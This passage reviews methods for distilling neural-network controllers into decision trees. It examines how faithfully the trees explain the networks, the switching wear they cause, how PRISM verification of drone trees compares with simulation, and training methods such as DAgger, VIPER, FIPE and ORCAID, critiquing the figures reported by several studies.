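A decision tree that reproduces a controller exactly keeps any guarantee the controller has. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) describes a tool that builds such trees from controllers that list all the permitted actions in each state. For a car's cruise control, these might be to decelerate or stay in neutral. The tool keeps splitting the states until all those in a leaf have the same list, so the tree permits exactly what the original did. The tool needs a table of states and permitted actions, which a neural network doesn't provide.

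### Wear from abrupt switching

A tree can also swing between actions, as the Pong paddle did, without ever failing. It jumps between two leaves' fixed actions whenever the state hovers around a threshold. Suppose a building needs half of its heater's power. The network holds the heater at 50%. A tree whose leaves offer only 0% and 100% alternates between them every five minutes. The temperature hardly differs, so the return may not differ either, but the tree switches the heater 12 times an hour. One way to measure this is to add up the changes in the action $a_t$ over an episode of $H$ steps:

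$$W = \sum_{t=2}^{H} |a_t - a_{t-1}|$$

With full power counted as 1, $W$ stays at zero for the network and grows by 12 an hour for the tree.

This kind of wear may not show up in operating cost at all. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) compares two neural controllers that achieved the same cost, although one kept switching equipment on and off for no benefit. Raising the switching penalty a hundredfold did not stop this. In 48% of that controller's on–off decisions, its output was within one unit of the switching threshold, where a small disturbance can reverse the decision. These controllers were not trees, so abrupt switching is not unique to distilled policies.

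Good evidence about distilled trees is scarcer. The pole-balancing tree that kept reversing its force comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project with inconsistent figures. It reports that the pole swung about 0.5 radians to either side, although an episode should fail beyond 0.209. It also claims that the test runs prove mathematically that the swing stays within safe limits, which 50 simulated episodes can't do. The switching is plausible, but the study is a poor guide to its severity.

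Abrupt switching can also come from the teacher, as it did in the video tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how many switching operations each grid controller carried out. Two controllers could keep a grid running equally long but wear out its switches at very different rates.

Linear formulas in the leaves make the action change gradually within each leaf, and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) uses formulas with very few features to keep them readable. The action can still jump where two leaves meet. Another remedy is to make the controller wait before it switches back. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a robot that hands control to a cautious backup when risk is high and returns it to the normal controller only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds.

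Adding a waiting rule to a distilled tree might lower its agreement with the network, because the tree would sometimes keep its previous action after the network had changed its own. The rule would also invalidate any earlier proof about the tree, since the action would depend on a timer as well as the original features. The behaviour-tree paper addresses this by making the timer part of the state and proving that its guarantee of reaching the goal still holds.

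## How is fidelity judged when the network is in control and the distillate explains it?

When the network stays in control, the distilled tree should do whatever the network would do, including making the same mistakes. A tree that earns a higher return than the network is therefore a worse description of it. *ReShap* compares two imitators of a network that plays LunarLander. A decision tree matched the network in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression matched it in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. The researchers treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one, which makes sense for choosing a replacement. As an explanation, the tree is slightly better, though anyone using it to predict the network's action would be wrong more than one time in five.

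People also use an explanation to predict what the network would do in other circumstances, so the distillate must do more than match the network's recorded actions. Suppose a grid network rearranges substation 3 whenever line 11 is loaded above 90% of its limit. A tree does the same whenever element 8 is on busbar 2, and in every recorded state these two conditions hold together. The tree matches the network's actions in the states the network visits, but not in the *what-if states* that operators ask about, such as a recorded state with only line 11's load lowered to 70%. It also fails a test of whether the same inputs drive both policies.

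### The same action in visited states

This test needs whole held-out episodes with the network in control, and the episodes should vary as much as real operation does.

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, fitted trees to networks that play 13 Atari games. They trained each tree on 25 episodes that differed in how long the player stood idle at the start, then tested it on five episodes with longer delays. In Space Invaders, the tree matched the network in 99.5% of test states. Agreement was only 65.3% in a second version of the experiment, in which the game also repeated the player's previous action at random a quarter of the time. Agreement was lower with the random repeats in 11 of the 13 games. Without the repeats, the test episodes were probably close copies of the training episodes.

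*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that very small trees, with only as many leaves as there are actions, matched their agents in 97% of decisions on a task in the strategy game StarCraft II, but in only 68% for a simulated two-legged robot. Letting the trees grow without limit never raised agreement by more than four percentage points, and on the StarCraft task it lowered agreement to 86%.

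Randomness in the network also limits how accurately any tree can predict its actions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of how well language models explain themselves, points out that nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives inconsistent answers. The same is true of a grid-control network that samples its switching actions at random, so operators need a log of the actions it took.

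### The same action in what-if states

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) describes two questions that operators ask about controllers of computer networks: why the controller chose one action over another in a given state, and why it chose different actions in two similar states. Answering either requires knowing which change in the state would have changed the action.

A tree can easily produce an explanation, but the explanation may apply only to the tree. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for answering "why not" questions. In its example, an agent with three barracks does not build another. The method finds the last test on the tree's path, which checks whether there are more than two barracks, and changes the number to 1.99, just below the threshold. The tree then chooses to build barracks, so the explanation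 contrasts 3 with 1.99. The method never gives the changed state to the agent, which might still not build.

Checking the network's response to a changed state takes only one more computation, but that state has to be possible. In a game, for example, a player cannot have 1.99 barracks. In a power grid, nobody can lower the load on one line alone. A team would have to change the demand instead, use the simulator to compute the new flows, and then give the resulting state to both policies.

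Agreement on recorded states is a poor measure of whether these answers are correct. Suppose a network rearranges a substation once a line passes 80% of its limit, but the tree does so only above 90%. If only one in 200 recorded states has the line between 80% and 90%, and the policies match in all the others, agreement is 99.5%. But the tree will always give the wrong answer when an engineer asks what the network would have done at 85%.

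Patel and colleagues' method predicts how an action will affect each part of the reward, such as picture quality and stalling in a streamed video, rather than distilling a policy. To learn about actions the controller would avoid, they include simulated runs that begin with an exploratory action. They score their explanations separately for actions the controller takes and actions it doesn't. A team could similarly report a tree's agreement separately for visited states and what-if states.

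In one of their examples, a controller picks medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looks much the same. The predictions show that high quality would have led to more stalling in the first state. A tree could only have shown a threshold separating the two states, not what would have happened on the other side of it.

### The same reasons

Researchers can change the inputs and see whether both policies respond, since a tree's tests can't be compared directly with a network's weights. Sieusahai and Guzdial did this with their Atari networks. They had converted each picture into a list of sprites (connected patches of one colour, such as a ball or a paddle) with their positions and velocities. For 200 recorded states in each game, they ranked the sprites by Shapley value, a measure of how much a feature contributes to a prediction. They then replaced the features of the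 top tenth with values from other states, choosing from 800 possible replacements the one that most weakened the imitator's original choice. They gave this altered state to the network.

The network changed its action in 72% of cases on average across the games, which the researchers take as a sign of strong alignment between the tree and the network. But the results vary widely and are only weakly related to action agreement. In Gopher, the tree matched the network in 98.1% of unseen states, yet the network changed its action in only 46.8% of the altered ones. In Boxing, the figures were 58.0% and 86.0%.

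The 72% is also hard to interpret without a control. The researchers don't report how often the network changed its action when they replaced sprites that mattered little to the imitator. A network might change its action in half of all altered pictures, whichever sprites were replaced. The test also counts any change as a match, even if the network moves left where the imitator would now fire. It can't find inputs that affect only the network. The imitator was an ensemble of 100 trees, which is much harder to read than one tree.

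Comparing how both policies respond to the same change would be more informative. Suppose a team swaps the busbar position of element 8 in 100 grid states. If the tree changes its action in 60 of them and the network in only five, the busbar position strongly affects the tree but hardly affects the network. Changing line loads in the same way would show which loads affect the network but not the tree. The grid tree probably has this problem, since it relies mainly on a busbar position while its network relies mainly on the load on line 11. The tree is therefore a doubtful explanation of the network, however well it runs the grid.

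### Checking explanations at run time

While the system is running, a team can check fidelity at each step instead of relying on averages. The system can compute the tree's action alongside the network's and show the tree's reasoning only if the two match. If they differ, it shows the network's action and a warning that no explanation is available. The check takes little computation because a small tree chooses an action in a few comparisons. It catches every case in which the tree would name the wrong action, and logging the results gives a running count of disagreements under real conditions.

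The check can't detect when the tree and the network choose the same action for different reasons. In the substation 3 example, the tree passes at every step as long as element 8 is on busbar 2 whenever line 11 is heavily loaded. An engineer who trusts the tree's explanation might move element 8 to stop the switching, but the network would keep switching. Two policies can also match by chance, particularly when one action is much more common than the rest.

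A stronger check would take each test on the tree's path, move the tested feature well past its threshold, and recompute the tree's and the network's actions. No path in the grid tree has more than 18 tests, so this would take at most 18 extra runs of each policy per step. If the tree's action changes and the network's doesn't, that test probably has no counterpart in the network.

### From a checked tree to its network

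Farooq and Iqbal used trees to assess the safety of the drone networks from which the trees were distilled. In their simulation, five drones move around a 20-by-20 grid to capture three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves in one of four directions, and sends one of 128 messages to any drones in range. Each drone's tree learned from 100,000 recorded decisions, and the 97.9% agreement mentioned earlier was measured on 20,000 others. The trees used hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the raw observations, agreement was 78.2%.

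The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random steps. They checked 18 properties: five about safety, six about progress towards the targets, and seven about cooperation. Sixteen met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The other two fell short, with a 43.8% probability of capturing all three targets (50% was required) and a 68.8% probability that the drones would take on different roles (75% was required). The researchers then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the 18 properties.

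| Property | Checked model | Network | Difference (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Any boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum distance kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

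The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points and the others by up to 4.4. Every difference in the table exceeds its margin, though the one for collisions only just does, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. Farooq and Iqbal nonetheless describe the safety differences as within the 95% intervals. The networks did better than the checked model on all six measures, so the model's estimates were conservative. But the comparison omits two of the five safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying in communication.

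Some of the difference comes from noise that the researchers added. In the model that PRISM checked, a drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the tree's, more often in leaves with mixed decisions. Without this noise, the collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25% and the boundary figure from 2.1% to 1.9%, both closer to the networks' figures. Random noise is also a poor model of real disagreement, because a fixed tree and a fixed network that differ in a state will differ there every time.

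On average across leaves, about 94% of held-out decisions matched the leaf's action. If this average weighted each leaf by how often drones reached it, it should be close to the overall agreement of 97.9%. The leaves that drones seldom reach are therefore probably less faithful than those they reach often.

Farooq and Iqbal explain the small safety differences by noting that only 7% of disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. The study doesn't report the agreement rate in those states, and it could still be poor, as the earlier base-rate example showed. The 7% is also not negligible, because with 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, each drone would have about 0.29 close-range disagreements in a full-length episode, or about 1.5 across all five drones. The similar collision rates suggest that most of these do little harm, but that evidence comes from the simulations.

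The study also overstates how certain its collision estimate is. PRISM can't easily handle all the drones at once, so the researchers analysed them in pairs and added up the risks. They estimated the behaviour of the surrounding drones from recorded runs, and put the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the worst-case error is 1.68 points. Farooq and Iqbal claim the total is still well below the 1% threshold, but the error alone exceeds it, and adding the estimated risk of 0.41% brings the total to 2.09%. For five drones, which form ten pairs, an estimated risk of 0.3% plus a worst-case error of 0.8 points gives 1.1%.

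That worst case is probably too pessimistic, since the riskiest of the 21 pairs had an estimated collision probability of only 0.042%. The researchers expect that a more conservative model would put the collision risk at about 0.8%, which would meet the threshold, but by a much thinner margin than the headline figure of 0.3%.

The simulations are the best evidence about the networks. About 20 of the 10,000 episodes included a collision, so the rate is well below 1%, and that estimate doesn't depend on the trees. A tree could still help people understand how collisions happen. Farooq and Iqbal suggest tracing the paths to collision-prone leaves, which gives readable subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. But they don't report agreement with the networks within those subtrees, or test whether the networks respond to the same features.

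Their results also apply only to drones that start in random positions. A team could run PRISM again for drones that start close together, but it would need new simulations to find out whether the trees still match the networks. The researchers recommend monitoring the system during deployment.

### Do people notice when an explanation is wrong?

Someone can read a tree correctly and still misunderstand the network. *ReShap* describes a study in which 50 people saw four game states and a tree that imitated an MsPacman network. They predicted which action the tree would choose, then rated their trust in it. Even a perfect score would only show that people can follow a tree. The questions also give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree tests feature 13 first, so the two don't seem to match. The researchers chose this tree partly because it outperformed the network, but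 that difference in performance counts against it as an explanation.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested whether explanations helped people predict an agent's actions, which is closer to what operators need. Ninety people watched clips of StarCraft II agents, asked why the agents had or hadn't taken certain actions, and then predicted the next action in new clips. Without explanations, they were right 38% of the time on a combat task and 62% on a rescue task. With explanations, they were right 60% and 80% of the time. These explanations combined a tree with a causal diagram and a forecast of the agent's later actions, so the tree may account for only part of the improvement. The scores also don't separate out cases in which the tree was wrong about the agent, so they don't show whether its errors misled people.

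Experiments on other kinds of model suggest that the information shown with a model can mislead people. *How do I fool you?* showed, in a study with domain experts, that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a problematic model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested a biased model that made decisions about bar exam candidates. Some participants saw only basic information about the model, one candidate's profile and the decision, while others also saw material such as accuracy statistics. The additional material led to unjustified support for the model. An agreement figure printed beside a tree could have the same effect.

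Explanations may be most misleading to people who can't judge the answer for themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure how to solve a problem were the most likely to accept a language model's wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning. People who knew how to solve the problem did very well with the same kind of summary. The unsure group was less likely to accept wrong answers when shown arguments both for and against an answer.

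In contrast, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found in one experiment that deliberately unfaithful explanations lowered people's trust in a language model's suggestions. But the participants rated their own trust in an imagined newsroom task, and a model instructed to lie about its reasoning may produce explanations that seem odd, whereas a distilled tree's explanation looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

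None of these four experiments involved a controller, but a team could adapt the method used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. That paper gave language models' explanations of their own behaviour to other models, which used them to predict what the first model would do. About 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. To measure how often a distilled tree misleads people, the team could ask several readers to predict the network's actions from the tree and count the cases where all of them are wrong.

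### Finding faults with an imperfect tree

A tree that doesn't fully match its network can still help people find faults, because they can confirm each suspicion on the network itself. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, which extracts a decision tree from a trained model and produces a report on how far to trust the model. They applied it to published models for detecting security problems in network traffic and found some that relied on shortcuts or spurious correlations, and some that were vulnerable to data unlike their training data. These models were classifiers, but Bastani and Kim (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, had already proposed using extracted trees to debug control policies.

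*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a team that used Trustee repeatedly. The first trees pointed to a shortcut based on TTL, a counter in each data packet that drops by one at every router. The team collected new data to remove this shortcut, but the next trees pointed to another, based on a setting in the reply traffic. After another round of data collection, the models appeared free of shortcuts, though the team could not rule out other hidden biases.

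In both rounds, the trees from all the models had identical top tests. The models may all have used the same shortcut, but a fitting procedure could also pick the same strong feature for any model that is accurate on the same data, whether or not the model relies on it. The team therefore needed evidence from the models themselves, and the models' poor generalisation provided some.

In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) made this confirmation part of their method. They trained a readable network as a stand-in for a black-box model of driving scenes and searched it for small image patches that influenced its output. They then showed that the same patches significantly affected the black box.

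This kind of search can confirm a fault but can't rule one out. If a tree contains a suspicious rule, a few tests on the network can show whether the network behaves the same way. If the tree looks sound, the network may still have a fault that the tree was too small to copy.

### Diagnosing an incident

Suppose a storm takes out two power lines, the network rearranges substation 3, and part of a city loses power. The operator wants to know why the network did that, and whether a different load or a different switch would have kept the power on. The tree is least tested in rare states like this one, and a wrong explanation may be hard to spot because the right answer isn't obvious.

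The run-time check prevents some wrong explanations, but not all. Suppose the tree matches the network's action in 50 of 100 incidents and identifies the right inputs in 35 of those. Without the check, 65 of the 100 explanations would be wrong. With it, the operator gets no explanation in 50 incidents, a correct one in 35, and a wrong one in 15, so 30% of the explanations shown are still wrong.

The network is still available after the incident. If the system saved the full state and the executed action at each step, engineers can run the network again on the minutes before the switch. They can lower the demand that was loading line 11 and see whether the network still rearranges substation 3. They can also simulate the rest of the evening with substation 8 rearranged instead. They can use the tree to choose which inputs to change first, which saves time when the state is a long list of numbers.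 But before an incident report names one of the tree's rules as the cause, the engineers should check that changing the input in that rule changes the network's action.

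## Which training methods narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Most remedies address a specific cause of the gap. If the recordings contain few emergencies, a team can let the tree control the simulated system and record more of them. If the fitting procedure treats all errors alike, the team can give dangerous ones more weight. If an ordinary tree needs many splits to approximate a diagonal boundary, the team can use tests that combine several variables. Some of these changes produce a better controller but a less faithful description of the network, so the right method depends on what the tree is for.

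### Letting the tree reach its own states

*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, is a method that Ross and colleagues proposed for the mismatch between the states a teacher reaches and the states its student reaches. It works in rounds:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to all the records so far.
3. Put the tree in control of the simulator. In every state it reaches, record the action the network would have chosen, but carry out the tree's.
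4. Add the new records to the old ones and return to step 2.

In the earlier overload example, an overload reached its second step once in 50,000 steps under the network and once in 500 under the tree. A recording of 50,000 steps therefore contains about one such state if the network is in control and about 100 if the tree is, each labelled with the network's response.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured the loop's effect by removing it from ORCAID. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, their depth-2 model earned 90% of the network's reward with the loop and 72% without it. On a pendulum task, the loop made no difference at the depth they chose. Their version adds a state only if the two policies differ widely there. For a single action between −1 and 1, the policies' choices must differ by more than 1, so the loop never corrects smaller errors.

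DAgger needs a simulator because the tree will cause blackouts while it is being trained. It also relies on the network's outputs in states that may never have appeared in the network's own training.

The method is mainly useful when the tree will replace the network. When the tree is meant to explain the network, states that only the tree would reach matter less, and leaves used for them are unavailable for states the network reaches. The extra states do help with what-if questions. A team building an explanation could run the loop but keep the tree that best matches the network on held-out episodes run by the network, instead of the tree with the highest return.

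### Weighting states by the cost of an error

VIPER adds one step to this loop. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the records. It chooses each state with probability proportional to its criticality score $c(s)$, which is the network's value for the state minus its Q-value for the worst action. CART then fits the resampled data as usual. On average, this has the same effect as multiplying each error by its state's score. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

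Weighting changes the outcome of the earlier example, in which a tree had one split left and 10,000 recorded states, 20 of them emergencies. If each emergency counts 100 times as much as a routine state, the 20 emergencies in leaf B have a total weight of 2,000, while the 980 idle states have a total weight of 980. The leaf's action therefore changes from *do nothing* to the emergency switch.

| Last split | Routine errors left | Emergency errors left | Agreement | Fall in weighted impurity |
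|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,180 | 0 | 88.2% | – |
| Leaf A | 980 | 0 | 90.2% | 0.030 |
| Leaf B | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0.110 |

CART now splits leaf B. The weighted tree matches the network in every emergency but in only 98.0% of all states, whereas the unweighted tree matched it in 99.8% of all states but in no emergencies. Under the penalties assumed earlier, the weighted tree's errors reduce return by 200, compared with 90,000 for the unweighted tree.

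A weight of about 11 would have been enough to make CART choose leaf B. At weights above 49, the emergency switch becomes the leaf's majority action. This is harmless if CART then splits the leaf, but if the tree reaches its leaf limit first, it will rearrange substation 8 on 980 quiet occasions.

Very large weights also crowd out ordinary data. With a weight ratio of 4,500 to 1, which matches the assumed costs, about 9,000 of 10,000 draws would be copies of the same 20 emergencies. The other 1,000 draws would come from 9,980 routine states, so more than nine in ten of those states would not appear in the training set.

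Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on Atari Pong. They ran VIPER for 80 rounds of ten games each and looked for the smallest tree from each method that reached a given score.

| Score (−21 to 21) | VIPER nodes | DAgger nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" suggests that VIPER's trees are smaller because the weights favour critical states. Measuring the smaller tree's robustness took under three seconds per state, against 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree with the same perfect score. But the VIPER tree's 769 nodes include 385 leaves, too many for most people to read in full. The comparison also covers only size and reward, so the smaller tree may match the network less often than the larger one.

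VIPER takes its weights from the teacher's Q-values, which are least reliable in the rare states where the weights matter most. Suppose two lines fail at once, a situation that was very rare in the teacher's training, and only one switch prevents a blackout. The correct weight is 4,500. If the teacher wrongly estimates that every action is worth between 4,900 and 5,000, the weight is 100, and VIPER samples the state 45 times less often than it should. Conversely, if the teacher greatly underestimates one untried action in a harmless state, copies of that state can fill the training set.

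A team can limit the damage from inaccurate Q-values by giving every state near a physical limit a minimum weight, whatever its Q-values. It can also simulate a few actions from the highest-scoring states to check that their scores are accurate. Neither step helps with an emergency that never appears in the records, because both apply only to recorded states.

### Penalising departures from the teacher

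Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER and similar methods optimize for return when the purpose of extraction is to describe the network. VIPER's loss in a state is zero if the tree matches the network and $c(s)$ if it doesn't. A small tree can't match the network everywhere, so it gives up matches in states where $c(s)$ is low. In the weighted example, this lowered agreement by 1.8 percentage points.

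The criticism is valid for small trees, though VIPER gives a tree no credit for choosing a better action than the teacher network. Its loss penalizes every mismatch as if the tree had chosen the worst available action.

Their alternative, FIPE, scores a tree by its return minus a penalty for departing from the network:

$$R_t = U_t(s) - \eta\,\big(\pi_f(a \mid s) - \pi_T(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

Here $U_t(s)$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, $\pi_f(a \mid s)$ and $\pi_T(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities that the network and the tree give to action $a$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. If each policy always chooses a single action and $a$ is the tree's choice, the squared term is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, so every disagreement gets the same penalty $\eta$, whether the situation is routine or an emergency.

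The network and the tree share control while FIPE collects data, and the network's share shrinks over time. After each round, FIPE fits a new tree and keeps it only if it scores higher than the old one. It also maintains a library of at most ten trees, tests them briefly after every round and drops the worst. The penalty therefore helps FIPE choose among fitted trees but doesn't change how CART splits.

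Liu and colleagues tested FIPE against the scripted opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II in three battles: three units against three, eight against eight, and two weak units against a strong one. They report that VIPER succeeded in explaining the network only about 40% of the time in the third battle. The table gives their results for the other two, averaged over ten training runs with 20 test battles each.

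| Method | Agreement, 3 v 3 | Wins, 3 v 3 | Reward, 3 v 3 | Agreement, 8 v 8 | Wins, 8 v 8 | Reward, 8 v 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 17.0 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 11.8 |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 16.9 | 76.5% | 0.7% | 7.3 |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 18.5 | 79.1% | 24.0% | 12.9 |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 19.3 | 77.4% | 64.3% | 17.1 |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 18.3 | 76.9% | 78.8% | 18.4 |

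The results in the smaller battle are consistent with the criticism. VIPER agreed with the network less often than DAgger did and did not win noticeably more battles. FIPE's tree was far more faithful to the network than either and also won more often.

In the larger battle, VIPER matched the network as often as DAgger did but almost never won, so it can't have traded agreement for return. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to resampling, which discards many records and leaves VIPER with poor results in infrequent situations. Poor Q-values could have the same effect. FIPE's tree gained little here. Its support vector machine won more than three times as often with slightly lower agreement, but it is harder to read than a small tree.

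FIPE differs from the two competing methods in both its library and its penalty, so these results can't show how much the penalty contributed. The agreement figures are overall averages, so an operator can't tell from them whether the extra matches came in critical states.

FIPE is meant for explanation, but its score includes the return. Suppose one tree matches the network at every step and scores 17, while another earns a return of 19 but disagrees with the network ten times. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the second tree scores about 18 and ranks higher, even though it is the worse explanation. A team that only wants an explanation could drop the return from the score and penalize disagreements in critical states more heavily.

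### Better training states

A team can also enrich the data without Q-values, as the grid study did by keeping only stressed states. But a tree trained on this data learns nothing about quiet nights, so someone has to supply a rule for them.

Another option is to disturb the system while the network stays in control. A simulated opponent that disconnects lines at random, like the one in the multi-agent grid experiments, would create emergencies, and the team could record how the network responds. This data is particularly useful when the distilled policy is meant to explain the network, because the network could encounter the same states after a real outage. The training data will then contain far more outages than normal operation does, so the team still needs undisturbed episodes to measure overall agreement between the two policies.

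ORCAID spreads its training data more evenly by grouping similar visited states. It picks a group at random, takes the group's average state, adds noise to the continuous features and runs the network on the result to get an action. If emergencies make up 0.2% of visited states but five of 100 groups, they will make up about 5% of the new data.

The grouping matters more than the exact amount of noise. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut the number of groups for Swimmer from 100 to five, the depth-2 model's share of the network's reward fell from 90% to 70%. Cutting the noise by two-thirds lowered that share by one percentage point. In a power grid, though, noise can produce states that can't occur in the real grid.

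*Active sampling* chooses new inputs where they would most improve the tree. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN was an early method that generated its own queries. Suppose the recordings for one leaf show the network waiting when a line is at 70% of its limit and switching when it is at 98%, with nothing in between. CART puts the threshold halfway, at 84%. If the network starts switching at 75%, the tree is wrong between 75% and 84%. Querying the network at the midpoint halves the uncertain range, and five such queries narrow it from 28 percentage points to less than one.

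Active sampling takes little compute because each query requires one run of the network and no simulation. A verifier's counterexamples can serve as training data in the same way. The method works well when the distilled policy is used to explain the network, since the network's output is then correct by definition as long as the state is possible. When the distilled policy replaces the network, copying the network's threshold precisely is valuable only if that threshold is sensible.

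### Better features and slanted tests

Sometimes more data can't help because the tree has no compact way to express the network's rule. Hand-designed features made Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees much more faithful. In the earlier example of a network that switches when two line loads total more than 1, including their sum as a feature would replace the staircase with a single test, but someone has to know which combination to include.

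ORCAID searches for such combinations itself. At each split, it compresses the features into fewer dimensions and tries many random slanted boundaries, each drawn through a few recorded states. If the best boundary leaves too large an error, an optimiser adjusts it. ORCAID then fits a linear formula to each leaf and removes features that hardly affect the fit. Finally, it merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula.

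The table compares ORCAID with ordinary trees, also trained with a DAgger loop, on five of the nine tasks. Reward is shown as a share of the network's reward, and error is the mean squared difference between the distilled policy's actions and the network's, in thousandths.

| Task | ORCAID reward | ORCAID error | ORCAID size | Tree reward | Tree error | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 90% | 71 | 316 | 39% | 102 | 4,099 |
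| Double pendulum | 103% | 12 | 146 | 5% | 42 | 4,147 |
| Hopper | 89% | 51 | 720 | 17% | 56 | 4,238 |
| HalfCheetah | 78% | 51 | 3,215 | 47% | 72 | 6,032 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 59 | 62 | 95% | 58 | 2,384 |

On Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, the two students had nearly the same average error, but one kept 89% of the reward and the other 17%. On Swimmer, the ordinary tree did slightly better but was much larger. However, the size measure favours ORCAID because it counts a slanted test's coefficients only once, while for an ordinary tree it counts every feature at every leaf.

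ORCAID changes both the tests and the leaves, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also ran a version with slanted tests and a fixed action in each leaf. On Swimmer at depth 2, an ordinary tree earned 19% of the network's reward, this version 83% and full ORCAID 90%. On the pendulum at depth 4, the three earned 69%, 85% and 92%. The slanted tests therefore accounted for most of the improvement on both tasks.

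ORCAID's rules are harder to read than an ordinary tree's. One of the Swimmer models has a single test, but that test multiplies two joint angles and three speeds by different weights and checks whether the sum exceeds 0.4. Six language models nonetheless rated ORCAID's rules as easier to understand than ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks, and split evenly on Hopper and HalfCheetah. No people took part, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether an engineer could use the rules. ORCAID also took about 30 minutes to train on HalfCheetah, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

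Slanted tests can help whether the distilled policy is meant to replace the network or explain it. A replacement gets smooth actions within each region. The thresholds in an explanation can match the network's, which is useful if readers can follow the arithmetic.

### Making the network more like a tree

A team that hasn't yet trained its network can train it to behave in ways that short trees can imitate, as Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) did in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided the inputs into regions that experts recognise, such as patients at low and high risk. During training, they fitted a tree to the network's outputs in each region and measured its *average path length*, the mean number of tests an example passes through. If half the examples stop after two tests and half after six, the length is four.

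Training then minimises the network's errors plus a penalty on the region that needs the longest paths:

$$\sum_n \text{error}(x_n) + \lambda \max_r \mathrm{APL}_r$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathrm{APL}_r$ is the average path length in region $r$. Penalizing the sum of $\mathrm{APL}_r$ over all regions worked badly, because training could reduce a simple region to one constant answer and leave a difficult one as complex as before. For example, if a grid controller treated emergencies as a separate region, its constant answer there might be *do nothing*.

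Path length jumps when the fitted tree changes, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. Wu and colleagues train a small extra network for each region to predict the path length from the main network's weights. They also replace the maximum over regions with a smoother function that penalizes several of the most complex regions at once. With the plain maximum, complexity alternated between two regions, and training needed about nine times as many passes through the data.

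On six classification datasets, the trees matched their networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of examples. The researchers don't aim for 100%, because they want the network to be able to differ from the tree on difficult examples. In a controller, those examples may well be the critical states. A stronger penalty would raise agreement but lower the network's accuracy.

Training is also slower. With five regions in the intensive-care data, generating examples for the extra networks took about 6.6 seconds, and training those networks took another 40. With an ordinary penalty on weight size, a full pass through the data took 2.4 seconds. These were supervised tasks with fixed data, whereas any change to a controller also changes the states it visits.

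The method is useful for explaining a network that will stay in control, if its designers can accept some loss of performance for a better explanation. They can't use it to explain a network that is already running, because retraining produces a different controller.

### Optimising the tree after distillation

A team can keep improving a distilled tree by editing it and measuring its return. The usage-based algorithm in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* removes rarely used nodes in batches. If removing a batch lowers the reward too much, the algorithm splits the batch in half to find the nodes responsible. Two limits control how far the reward may drop. With a starting reward of 200, a tolerance of 5% and a floor of 80%, the first pruned tree must score at least 190. Each later tree may score up to 10 less than the one before, down to a minimum of 160.

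On LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree earned a reward of 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32. Reward can recover as a tree shrinks, though it varied so much between episodes that part of the difference may be chance. On Acrobot, a jointed arm that has to swing upwards, pruning sometimes raised the reward above the original tree's. The researchers suggest that pruning removed branches that had overfitted.

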